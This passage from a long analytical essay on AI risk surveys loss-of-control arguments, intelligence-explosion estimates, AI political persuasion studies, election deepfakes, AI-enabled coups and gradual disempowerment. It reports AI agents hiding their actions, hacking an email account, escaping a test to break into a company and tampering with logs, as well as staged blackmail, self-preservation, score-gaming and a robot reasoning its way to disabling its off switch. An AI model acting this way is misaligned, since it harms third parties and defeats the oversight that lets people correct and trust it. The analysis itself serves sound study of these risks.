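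4. People who try to stop or correct the system are then in its way.
5. A system much more capable than people can get past their resistance.
6. So people lose control, unless the system gives enough weight to their welfare or to their right to correct it.

The third step is instrumental convergence, which most of Severin Field's respondents barely knew. Here, a system can have a goal without a conscious desire. A chess program has one because it reliably picks moves that lead to a win, whatever its opponent does.

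Hinton gives the example of an AI system asked to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent system would conclude that the best method is to get rid of people. A really smart one would work out that people wanted less carbon dioxide for a better world to live in, and that removing them was probably not what they meant. Although this example suggests that greater intelligence makes AI safer, Hinton says that "being intelligent and wanting what we want" are very different things. A system can understand exactly what its users meant and still pursue something else. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) summarises an interview with *The Atlantic* in which Hinton said that the main concern of today's systems is to achieve whatever goal they have, not our well-being.

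He also doubts that an AI's good intentions would be enough to keep people in charge. A very benevolent superintelligence would push people aside only when its mission required it, he said, but it would often take control anyway "because that's the way to get stuff done", much as an adult takes the shoelaces from a child who is struggling to tie them. On this account, loss of control is more likely than extinction because it can happen without killing anyone.

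The argument depends most on its fifth step, which Hinton defends mainly by analogy. He compares people supervising a superintelligence to a five-year-old supervising a tough adult, and he notes that nature has few examples of a less intelligent system controlling a more intelligent one. The analogy leaves out some of our advantages, since people build the AI system, can first run a thousand copies of it in a test environment, and own the power stations it depends on. Hinton would answer that the intelligence gap could be far larger than that between child and adult, and that a system could use persuasion to get round physical safeguards. ChinaTechNews quotes Bengio on the same worry, that an AI system could talk someone into acting for it without breaking through a technical defence.

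### Bengio's four routes

In May 2023, Bengio described four ways an AI system could come to pursue dangerous goals. DW summarised them when the extinction statement appeared.

The most important reason for this fear was that people might give AI malicious instructions. People had already asked ChatGPT to plan world domination, and a more capable system might carry out such a plan. Making AI more obedient would increase this danger, because the system would be doing exactly what its user wants.

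Bengio's second route to losing control is a badly specified goal. Suppose a company tells an AI agent, a system that takes actions on its own, to cut the number of customer complaints, and the agent meets that target by disabling the complaints form. The company can restore the form, but a similar mistake by a system that ran a power grid would be harder to undo.

The third route is harmful subgoals, on which Bengio and Hinton agree. The fourth is selection, by which AI systems might come to behave selfishly to survive, as animals do. If some versions of an agent are slightly harder to shut down or replace, more of them will still be running later, and developers may copy them without intending this result. But unlike animals, which reproduce by themselves, AI systems are still copied by people who choose among them, so for now selection favours what customers buy, along with any bad behaviour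 that developers fail to notice.

By September 2026 Bengio had a simpler account of the danger. He told the UN meeting that serious risk arises when a system has a misaligned goal, is capable enough to pursue it and operates in an environment that allows it to act. In principle, removing any one of these conditions would prevent the risk. The containment letter he signed in October demands sealed test environments as a short-term measure, which is meant to remove the third condition. But he doesn't think such defences can be the only safeguard for long, because a more capable system will find more ways out.

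### Training that rewards the score

In the Hinton Lectures, given over three nights in November 2026, Paul Christiano offered the clearest explanation of why a system would pursue a goal that nobody gave it. Christiano, who recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training adjusts the model to produce more of what they rate highly. He and his host now call the method a temporary band-aid.

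Training rewards a high score, which is only a stand-in for real help. A model can score well on a hard task by doing it, or by producing something that looks finished to the person or program marking it. When the marker cannot tell these apart, both earn the same reward, and if the second is easier, training will tend to favour it. Better marking reduces the problem, but marking well becomes harder as models take on work that people cannot check.

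Christiano illustrated this with a safety evaluation that the UK AI Security Institute ran on Anthropic's model Claude. To complete a challenge, a Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When the software's human maintainer obstructed it, the agent hid what it had done and hacked the maintainer's email. It also created a second agent to pose as an ordinary user and argue that the request was reasonable. The episode fits Christiano's explanation well, but one case cannot show that the scoring caused the behaviour, since a model could also have picked up such tricks from the human writing in its training data.

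Christiano opened the first lecture by forecasting a "high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. In such a takeover, AI systems pursuing their own goals would "call the shots", and people who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Christiano puts the probability at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible, and hopes governments will slow it down. Christiano also sees "meaningful risk" in the next six to 12 months. In *Driverless*, Wells (2026) put this forecast under the line that AI "will probably kill most of us", which is stronger than the words he quotes. Christiano's coin-flip estimate was for a takeover, though Christiano thinks it "reasonably likely" that many people would die during or soon after one.

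Even so, Christiano's estimate is far higher than that of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, whose median expert gave a 1% chance of a catastrophe by 2030 that kills a tenth of humanity, even if AI advances rapidly. The estimates concern different events, but that hardly explains such a wide gap. At least one of them is badly wrong, and neither comes from a method with a record of success on questions like this.

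### LeCun's objection

LeCun thinks the argument starts from a false premise, because designers choose an AI system's objectives. In his view, people seek power over one another because evolution shaped them as a social species, and a machine will have no such drive unless somebody builds it in. He proposes systems that can act only to satisfy objectives their designers write down, including guardrails that the system cannot override. He expects engineers to improve these step by step, as they did with jet engines.

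Stuart Russell often uses the example of a robot that fetches coffee to explain why a machine might resist being switched off. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for delivering the coffee and 0 otherwise, and there is a 5% chance that someone will switch it off on the way. Its expected reward is 0.95 if it leaves the switch alone and 1 if it disables the switch first. A robot that maximises expected reward will therefore disable the switch, even though nobody programmed it to preserve itself.

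LeCun would respond by changing the objective. With a penalty of 0.1 for touching the switch, the robot gets only 0.9 for disabling it, so it leaves the switch alone. This works because the example has only one forbidden move, which the designer has thought of. A more capable robot might persuade the person not to press the switch, or lock the door, and each of these would need its own penalty. LeCun can say that engineers always find such gaps by testing and then close them. Hinton replies that people will not get a second chance if AI ever takes over.

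The signatories also reply that designers today choose the data and the scoring, and training then produces a system whose goals nobody wrote and nobody can simply read off. In his essay *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, published on 11 September 2026, Bengio cited agents that had coordinated "toward goals nobody had specified". This seems right for current systems, and it is a serious problem for anyone who says that designers are in charge. It is a weaker objection to LeCun's own position, because he doesn't want to build advanced AI this way and has long regarded today's language models as a dead end. He and the signatories disagree about whether someone will build a system with reliable written objectives before companies build very powerful ones without them.

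### When AI does the research

The fear of losing control depends on how fast AI improves. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design even better machines, and called the result an intelligence explosion. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes this as a chain in which one system creates a second, the second creates a third, and so on. The danger is that capabilities could speed up relative to safety research and society's ability to respond.

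On 28 September 2026, Hinton and Bengio published a paper on this with 20 co-authors, including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The paper came from a University of Cambridge programme on AI policy, and its authors wrote in a personal capacity (Stan, 2026, *The window for action may close*). *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a feedback loop in which AI systems take over research tasks, which has the same effect as hiring more and faster researchers. This larger workforce then builds better AI systems, which take over still more of the research.

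Chan and colleagues concentrate on software because a company can use improved software almost immediately, while new chips can take years. They calculate that if AI matched human experts at AI research and cost about as much to run as it does now, a single leading company's computers could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies employ today.

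AI already does some of the work of developing AI, at least by the companies' own figures. AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. The second figure is more relevant to an intelligence explosion, since AI can write most of a company's code while people still decide what to build. "Tentative extrapolations" of recent trends suggest that AI will be able to carry out months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. Full automation would also require AI to do the tasks that had proved hardest to hand over.

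Whether the loop speeds up or slows down depends on a quantity called *r*, the returns to research effort. Roughly, *r* is the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when the total amount of research behind it doubles. Each doubling of the total takes twice as much work as the one before, but the improved AI supplies a larger workforce to do it. If *r* is 1, the two effects cancel out and progress continues at a steady rate. If *r* is 1.5, the workforce grows by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8, so each doubling takes about 71% as long as the last despite requiring twice the work. If *r* is 0.5, the workforce grows by a factor of about 1.4, so each doubling takes about 41% longer than the last and progress slows.

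Chan and colleagues cite estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed in this range after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half, so a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

The paper acknowledges that this "if" depends on several uncertainties. The estimates come from limited data on a period when people did the research. Experiments also need computing power. If they need proportionally more of it as the largest training runs grow, the limited evidence suggests that a software-driven explosion is impossible, but nobody yet knows whether they do. A long training run can take three months or more, however clever the researchers are. Some tasks may be hard to automate. Data could also run short, although AI can practise on problems in mathematics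 and programming, where a computer can check the answers quickly. Fewer problems in biology can be checked this way. The paper concludes that the productivity gains have not yet reached the threshold for an explosion but are probably approaching it.

Hinton and Bengio name three risks. AI capabilities could outrun society's ability to adapt. For example, a new virus spreads by itself, but people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each person. As people stop taking part in AI research, they could lose oversight of it, and a misaligned system might then "poison" the development of its successors. A state or company could also turn a modest lead in AI into a decisive one, which would erode the checks on its power. At the extreme, they write, loss of control could end in the marginalisation or extinction of humanity.

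Chan and colleagues also give reasons for hope. AI might become superhuman in narrow fields long before it does so in general, and it might speed up safety research too. GovAI, a research organisation that employs Chan, summarises the paper in *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, which lists the proposed policies. These include auditors inside the companies and a possible speed limit on the growth of capabilities. The list does not include a prohibition, although Hinton and Bengio had both signed a call for one a year earlier.

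### Which steps have experimental support

The earlier steps of the argument now have a fair amount of evidence behind them, while the last ones have almost none.

| Step | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Training produces behaviour that designers did not intend | AI systems disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work | Well supported |
| Systems pursue harmful subgoals | OpenAI agents hacked an outside company during a test; models attempted blackmail in staged tests | Supported, mostly in tests |
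| Systems try to preserve themselves | Signs of self-preservation in some current models | Partly supported |
| Selection makes AI systems more selfish | An analogy with animals | Inference |
| Automated research leads to an intelligence explosion | Company figures and estimates of *r* | Extrapolation |
| A superhuman system defeats organised human resistance | No such system exists | Inference |
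| Loss of control ends in extinction | None that is direct | Inference |

The best evidence for the subgoal argument is an incident in July 2026, when roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had told them to work separately on cybersecurity tasks. According to Chan and colleagues, they coordinated through a makeshift message board, obtained internet access without permission, stole private information and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. Nobody had asked them to do any of this, but it helped with the task, as the argument predicts.

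*Introducing LawZero* lists tendencies towards self-preservation in existing models among Bengio's reasons for founding the organisation. Self-preservation is hard to establish, because a model that resists replacement in a staged test may be protecting its assigned task, imitating stories about AI or responding to cues in the scenario. The difference may not matter much to a safety engineer, since the model resists either way. But it matters for predicting what a model will do, because a system that protects only its current task should stop resisting when the task ends.

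The last two steps are harder to test. The agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to hide their tracks, but people found out anyway. One can read this as proof that human oversight works, or as an early version of something that oversight will miss once agents are better at hiding. Researchers who see AI as a normal technology take roughly the first view. No safe experiment could settle the question, because a decisive test would need a system that might defeat human oversight. Direct evidence for these steps would therefore be lacking whether or not they are true, so its absence can't count for much on either side.

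### Two remedies

Hinton accepts that AI might be far more powerful than we are and hopes to make it care about people. He told *The Atlantic* in September 2026, as Ma reports, that "maybe we're safer" if a more intelligent system has our well-being as its main concern. This would directly address the final step of his argument, but training is the only known way to achieve it. If training rewards the appearance of help, it may also reward the appearance of care, and people could find it very hard to tell whether the care was real. In November, he told Channel 4 News that there is a "significant chance" of AI exterminating humanity, and that we are "not putting nearly enough effort" into learning to share the planet with superintelligence (Kennedy, 2026, *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*).

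Bengio would rather build a "Scientist AI" that tries to understand the world without acting in it. Fortune (2026) reported in January that its developers would train it to give truthful answers through transparent, probabilistic reasoning. It would have no goals of its own and would not try to please or persuade its users. Without goals it would have no subgoals either, so the second step in Hinton's chain would not occur. The design grew out of a view Bengio already held in May 2023, when he recommended temporarily forbidding AI systems from pursuing goals in the real world.

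Bengio's proposal is the more concrete of the two, and Canada and Germany have committed CAN$300 million to LawZero to develop it. In October 2026 he wrote that he had "never been more confident" that AI could remain under human control. Like LeCun, he believes that the right design can produce a very capable system with no drive for power.

A Scientist AI might still leave much of the danger in place. A malicious user could ask it how to make a weapon and carry out the plan themselves, so it would need to refuse some questions. Companies also sell agents because customers want work done, and a careful AI that only answers questions may not compete well with agents. Someone could also turn it into an agent by connecting it to a program that acts on its answers. It could be more useful as a check on other AI, if operators asked it how likely each proposed action was to cause harm and blocked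 the risky actions.

Both men accept that a well-designed system doesn't protect anyone from a badly designed one built elsewhere, and both want governments to act. Bengio told the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026 that developers should have to demonstrate to independent experts that a system is safe to train as well as to deploy (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). He named misuse and the concentration of power alongside loss of control, and he has written separately on what AI could do to democracy. Hinton wants independent evaluators to test models and compares good regulation to a car's steering wheel rather than its brakes. "The whole point of regulation is not to stop people developing things," he said, according to Ma. That view is in tension with his signing of the superintelligence statement, unless he sees a ban on superintelligence as a way to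 guide the rest of AI development.

### Bengio's letter to company staff

On 8 October 2026, Bengio published an open letter to people who work at the leading AI companies, addressed to "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work". He asked them to consider whether they wanted to be part of an effort that might be pushing humanity towards the brink, and advised anyone who truly prioritises safety to leave.

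Bengio acknowledges real reasons to stay at an AI company, since staff have far more information and resources than outsiders. But he thinks the companies' safety work is failing to slow the race, because it sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also rejects the argument that an American company must build self-improving AI before China or less scrupulous rivals do. He thinks no country or company is prepared to build such systems safely, so it matters little who gets there first. Hinton described the same dilemma to Channel 4 News as a choice between joining the most careful company in the hope that it wins and trying to slow everything down, and he prefers the latter.

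One objection to leaving AI companies is that if the most cautious people go, the least cautious will build the systems. Coxon could warn the public about private fears at Anthropic because he had worked there. If most of the staff who shared those fears also left, later warnings would have to come from people who knew less. Bengio could answer that staff who stay also lend the companies their skill and reputation, and that the race has sped up despite years of safety work inside them. Neither side has much evidence about which effect is larger.

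He also has a stake in the answer, since he uses the letter to invite readers to join LawZero and similar groups, which he says lack "time, and people like you". A reader may reasonably discount the recruitment pitch, but his question to company staff is still fair because, by his own account, he avoided it himself for years.

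## How AI could weaken democracy

AI could weaken democracy even under human control, because the people who control it might use it against everyone else. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, Bengio (2023) considered both this danger and the danger of AI systems that nobody controls. He published the essay in the *Journal of Democracy* in September 2023, four months after the extinction statement.

Bengio uses "rogue" AI to mean powerful AI that pursues harmful goals, whether or not anyone intends the harm. An obedient system controlled by a dictator can therefore count as rogue. One of his examples is an army of AI trolls on social media, each studying a particular person and then trying to change that person's political opinions. A few individuals in control of superhuman AI would have more power than anyone in history, which he calls "a blatant contradiction with the very principle of democracy".

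Bengio also thinks a loss of democracy would make an AI catastrophe more likely, because a dictator cares mainly about keeping power and faces few checks on bad decisions. He compares such a regime to a machine-learning system that settles on one interpretation of its data, and a democracy to one that weighs every plausible interpretation. The comparison overstates how careful democracies are, since many of the companies racing to build frontier AI are based in them.

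### Bengio's network of laboratories

Bengio wants regulation but doubts it will be enough, because some countries will have weak rules and some people will ignore the rules. As a "Plan B", he proposes that a group of democracies fund non-profit laboratories to build safe AI that can defend people against rogue AI. The laboratories would get most of their money from governments but be independent of them, and their rules would forbid using AI for military or economic dominance. An umbrella organisation, ideally linked to the United Nations, would coordinate the laboratories and set safety standards.

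He wants several laboratories so that if a member country slid into autocracy, or a laboratory accidentally created a rogue AI, the other laboratories would have similarly capable systems to counter it. He distrusts companies in this role because an AI system that cannot act on its own is safer but sells less well. Governments might use the technology against foreign rivals or domestic opponents.

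Secrecy is the weakest part of the plan. The laboratories would keep their defensive methods and any advances in capability secret, so that criminals and rogue AI could not learn from them. But voters and outside scientists would then struggle to check what the laboratories were building, and would have to trust the umbrella organisation to do it. Because the laboratories would share their secrets with each other, a thief would need to break into only the least secure one. LawZero, which Bengio founded later, resembles one laboratory of this kind, but the plan depends on having several of roughly equal strength.

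### What the persuasion experiments found

Bengio's AI trolls were speculative in 2023. Since then, researchers have measured how far a conversation with AI can move people's political views. The largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), included 76,977 British adults, who rated their agreement with a political statement before and after a conversation. In the persuasion groups, one of 19 language models argued for one side, for about nine minutes on average. These people moved 9.4 points further towards the AI's side, on a 100-point scale, than a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

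Hackenburg and colleagues also tested what makes a model persuasive. Training a model with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, similar in size but refined differently after their initial training, differed by 3.5 points. Giving the model information about the person it was talking to added less than half a point, even though personalised propaganda is a common worry. Of the instructions tested, the most persuasive was to supply facts and evidence.

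That instruction also reduced accuracy. When the researchers told the newer version of GPT-4o to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinions by 15.9 points, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% in an average conversation. The false claims do not seem to be what persuades people, since a model told to make things up produced more of them but was no more persuasive. A model may simply get a larger share of its claims wrong when it has to produce many.

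Opinions on policy are probably easier to change than votes. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) therefore tested whether chatbots could change support for candidates. More than 2,300 Americans talked to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by two to three points out of 100. Likely Trump voters who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot moved 3.9 points towards her, according to Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*.

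The team repeated the experiment before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Smithsonian Magazine's *Can Chatting With an A.I. Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs?* reported shifts of about ten points there. The effect may have been smaller in the United States because Americans had already heard so much about Trump and Harris that a chatbot could add little. In Canada, the effect fell by more than half when the model could not cite facts. Here too, the chatbots' claims were not always accurate. Across countries and models, chatbots that supported right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those that supported left-leaning ones.

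*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with elite debaters and professional canvassers. The 56 debaters, including four world champions, chose the issues and were paid to prepare. AI still shifted participants' opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did, and 5.9 points further than the canvassers. Participants could also give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for the canvassers.

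The AI's advantage came mostly from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Participants were also bad at spotting falsehoods. Whether they felt their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

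| Study | Participants | Immediate effect of AI | What remained later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) | 76,977 in the UK | 9.4 points on policy | 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect after one month |
| Lin and colleagues, United States | More than 2,300 | 2 to 3 points on candidates | About a third after one month |
| Lin and colleagues, Canada and Poland | More than 1,500 and more than 2,100 | About 10 points on candidates | – |
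| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) | 6,923 in the UK | 12.9 points on policy, among people who later answered the follow-up | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |

Only about a seventh of the AI's effect lasted, but the human persuaders' effect had faded until it was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the conversations about Save the Children, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

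The evidence is mixed on whether conversation itself makes a message more persuasive. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The *Science* study found conversations 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message. The second finding is more convincing because its sample was very large, but both studies suggest that tailoring a message to its reader adds little.

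### From an experiment to an election

Lin and colleagues also asked people how they would vote if the election were that day, because a shift in support does not always change a vote. Someone whose support for a candidate rises from 20 to 30 points on the scale, for example, will still vote for the opponent. In the American experiment, the share choosing Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points after a conversation with the pro-Harris chatbot, and the share choosing Trump rose by 1.4 points after one with the pro-Trump chatbot.

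The effect on an election depends on how many voters have such a conversation. If a campaign got one voter in twenty to talk to the pro-Harris chatbot, Harris's share of the whole vote would rise by 2.1 × 0.05, or about 0.1 points. If only a third of the effect lasted until polling day, the gain would be about 0.035 points. If half of all voters had the conversation on the eve of the election, the gain would be about one point, enough to decide a close race.

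The number of voters a chatbot reaches therefore matters more than how well it argues. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in *Nature* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), puts the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point, so a conversation is probably more persuasive than an advert. But adverts reach people who never asked for them, while few voters will choose to spend ten minutes arguing with a campaign's chatbot, and those who do may already like the candidate. The participants in these studies were paid volunteers, and in the candidate experiments they knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) noted. In a real campaign, voters would also hear from the other side, which could use its own chatbot.

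The companies that run popular chatbots don't have this problem of reach, because hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. A company that quietly slanted its answers wouldn't need to recruit anyone, and it could repeat the effect across many conversations. The 2026 paper by Hackenburg and colleagues makes the related point that even if every campaign could use equally persuasive AI, its suppliers could tilt the contest by choosing which positions their models will argue for. But the paper also allows that cheap persuasion could help small charities and activists compete with richer opponents.

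The experiments show that AI can change many people's stated views in a single sitting. Nobody has tested whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate or weaken as people get used to them, so AI's effect on an election could be anything from negligible to decisive.

### AI in the elections of 2024 to 2026

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University reviewed all 78 cases of AI use in a database that the magazine WIRED had compiled from the 2024 elections around the world. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they reported that 39 of the cases involved no intent to deceive, although many people had expected AI to flood those elections with convincing lies. A Californian candidate with laryngitis, for instance, openly used a clone of his own voice to talk to voters.

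For each of the other 39 cases, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that the same deception would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars with video editors or voice actors instead of AI. In the United States, fact-checkers found that "cheap fakes", such as a real video slowed down to make a politician seem drunk, were seven times as common as AI-made content.

The best-known AI fake of that year was a recorded phone call in which a clone of Joe Biden's voice told people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. According to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*, the man who made it said it took him 20 minutes and cost $1. A voice impersonator would have charged more, but any serious campaign could have afforded one.

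Kapoor and Narayanan attribute the small effect of fakes to people looking for material that fits what they already believe. False stories therefore mostly reach people who agree with them, and producing more such stories converts few opponents. This argument seems right for fake pictures and recordings. It may not hold for conversations with chatbots, since in Lin and colleagues' American experiment, a chatbot changed candidate preferences most among people who opposed the candidate it was promoting.

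The database used in the review contains only the uses of AI that somebody noticed, and a similar list by the German Marshall Fund has 133 entries. Kapoor and Narayanan also did not measure effects on votes. They showed that the known deceptions did not need AI. This is good evidence that AI had not transformed political lying by 2024, but it cannot rule out an effect in a particular race.

Deceptive fakes may also be scarce for social reasons. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) found that political consultants and other creators often make their use of AI obvious, partly to avoid lawsuits and reputational damage. These incentives influence people with a reputation to lose but hardly restrain a foreign intelligence service.

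There is less evidence on the elections of 2025. The experiments in Canada and Poland took place just before real votes, but they measured what participants intended to do, and the chatbots had no role in the wider campaigns. In Portugal, researchers studied how people on the social network X brought chatbots into political discussions during that year's elections. This suggests AI was becoming part of ordinary political debate, but it does not show how anyone voted.

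Campaigns in the American midterm elections of November 2026 spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads, more than 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 cycle (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). The multiple is so large mainly because spending in 2024 was tiny, at most about $62,000 by the same figures. A month before the vote, Ridout and Franz (2026), in *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI-generated political ads*, found that many of the ads did not disclose their use of AI. Dale Leal (2026), in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*, reported that no federal rules covered the ads.

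The adverts don't seem to have achieved much. Groups affiliated with the Republican Party were responsible for 90% of them, and Republicans lost heavily. James Talarico, a Democrat and one of the candidates opponents deepfaked most, won a Senate seat in Texas. Javaid (2026) concluded in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that the adverts had failed to sway voters. The election results make a very large effect unlikely but can't exclude a small one, because nobody knows how the Republicans would have done without the adverts.

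In *Postmortem of AI ads* (2026), Javaid reported that the data AI companies gathered during the midterms will help them aim future adverts at very specific audiences. If personalisation adds less than a point to a conversation's persuasive effect, as the experiments suggest, campaigns that pay for better targeting may gain less than they expect.

*LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes a more worrying covert operation from the same autumn, in which Iranian operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world. Some legitimate outlets published them before OpenAI stopped the operation. Kapoor and Narayanan had argued that AI makes falsehoods easier to produce but no easier to distribute. In this case AI also helped with distribution,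 because editors believed the invented journalists were real. Ahmed and colleagues at the Brennan Center, a policy institute, also tested popular chatbots. The chatbots consistently resisted conspiracy theories about elections, but most could not recognise AI-made images, even ones they had made themselves.

Fakes could also do harm that vote counts don't show. Once voters know that recordings are easy to fabricate, a politician can dismiss a real one as fake, an advantage researchers call the liar's dividend. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that this danger is real. Before the midterms, *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) reported that experts feared both that voters would fall for fakes and that they would start to doubt what was real. The two problems can make each other worse, since someone who has fallen for a fake has good reason to distrust the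 next genuine recording.

### Rulers who need fewer people

Even dictators have always needed soldiers to carry out orders and officials to run the state, and these people can refuse. When Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in August 1991, elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could remove this check by doing the work of people who might refuse.

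The report concerns AI that surpasses top human experts in skills that matter for seizing power, such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyberattacks. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think the people most likely to try to seize power are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects, and that even established democracies are at risk.

They give three reasons why AI would help a plotter. Leaders could make an AI workforce loyal to them alone, whereas a human workforce always includes people with consciences of their own. Someone could also build secret loyalties into AI systems, and these might go unnoticed until governments and armies relied on the systems. Finally, a few people could have exclusive access to the most dangerous capabilities. An intelligence explosion would make this more likely, because a small lead in AI could quickly become a large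 one.

*Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025) describes three forms such a coup might take. Plotters could turn an existing army's AI against the state, a private group could build its own armed force, or an elected leader could use AI to dismantle checks and balances from within. The last probably needs the least technology, because a leader could replace obstructive civil servants with software, without needing robots.

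There is good historical evidence that rulers need cooperation, but the claim that AI will soon make it unnecessary is a forecast. Software cannot guard a parliament building, so a military coup would also need large numbers of drones or robots. But plotters would only have to replace enough soldiers that the rest could not stop the coup by refusing to take part. Much would depend on whether courts, opposition parties and loyal army units had AI of similar quality.

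Solving alignment would not remove this danger, since a plotter wants obedient AI. If alignment remains unsolved, a coup could also end with the AI taking power for itself. In a discussion of *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong, one reader pointed out that plotters would have to trust their AI to seize power and could not easily use people to keep it in check.

A change in who pays taxes could have a similar effect without a coup. A government that relies on income tax needs people to work, and workers can strike. If AI did most of the work and a few companies paid most of the tax, the government would have less reason to listen to anyone else. States that rely on oil revenue are a partial comparison. Many of them are not very accountable to their citizens, but Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Strong institutions may therefore survive the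 change, although Norway has always needed its workers, and a country where AI did most of the work would need them less.

Bengio (2025), in *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk*, listed the concentration of power among strong actors as one of three categories of catastrophic risk, alongside loss of control and "destructive chaos from weak actors". The remedies for these risks can conflict. Giving many people access to powerful AI makes it harder for one group to dominate but also gives more people the means to cause destruction. Restricting access has the opposite effects, and Bengio warned in 2023 that licensing could leave a few laboratories with excessive power.

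### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose their influence without anyone plotting to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that the ordinary, step-by-step adoption of AI could end in an existential catastrophe, even without a hostile AI system or a sudden jump in capabilities. Economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people to do the work and make the decisions, and that dependence weakens as AI takes over these roles.

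AI could weaken democracy through a series of reasonable decisions, without a dictator taking power. For example, a ministry might use AI to draft the rules for welfare benefits. At first, officials check every draft. As the AI improves, their corrections start to make the rules worse, so the ministry stops asking for them. Ten years later, no one on the staff could write the rules unaided. Voters can still elect a new government, but its ministers have to work through a system that they don't understand and can't replace.

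Competition makes the process hard to stop. A company that insists on human decisions may lose customers to one that doesn't, and a country that slows down may fall behind its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues think that preventing this outcome would take substantial effort, including comprehensive regulation, international coordination and basic research into strengthening human influence.

The evidence so far mainly shows that the early steps are happening. Anthropic estimates that AI completed 26% of its research and development work with only high-level supervision. This is an example of fast delegation, but the company's staff can still take the work back, and disempowerment begins when they no longer can. Measuring how much people use AI therefore won't show whether disempowerment has begun. A better test would be to switch off a government agency's AI for a week and see whether the staff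 could keep the agency running.

A critique of the idea, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), observes that accounts of this kind assume AI progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose power. That assumption needs a defence, because people would keep their votes and their courts for much of the process and could use them to change course. Kulveit and colleagues' best answer is probably that these institutions would be weakening at the same time. People also don't always use the extra time that a slow process gives them to react. Doctors warned about leaded petrol in the 1920s, but rich countries mostly phased it out only towards the end of the century.

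The ban on superintelligence that some signatories want might not prevent gradual disempowerment, because a society could hand over most of its important decisions to AI systems that are each far less capable than a superintelligence.

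## Human rights, work and the dispute over present harms

A country with free elections can still let AI harm some of its residents. A majority might vote for cameras that track an unpopular minority. Human rights exist partly to protect people in such cases. Everyone has these rights regardless of what the majority wants, and governments have a duty to respect them and to make companies respect them too.

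Signatories often invoke rights, but seldom precisely. Most of the concerns they raise over present harms are about privacy, equal treatment, life and livelihood.

### The UN call of 14 September 2026

Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, made the most prominent rights-based appeal in an open letter to countries and AI developers. The appeal came from one official, who cannot bind any government, though the Jamaica Observer's headline, *UN calls for ‘urgent action’ to rein in AI* (2026), attributed it to the UN as a whole.

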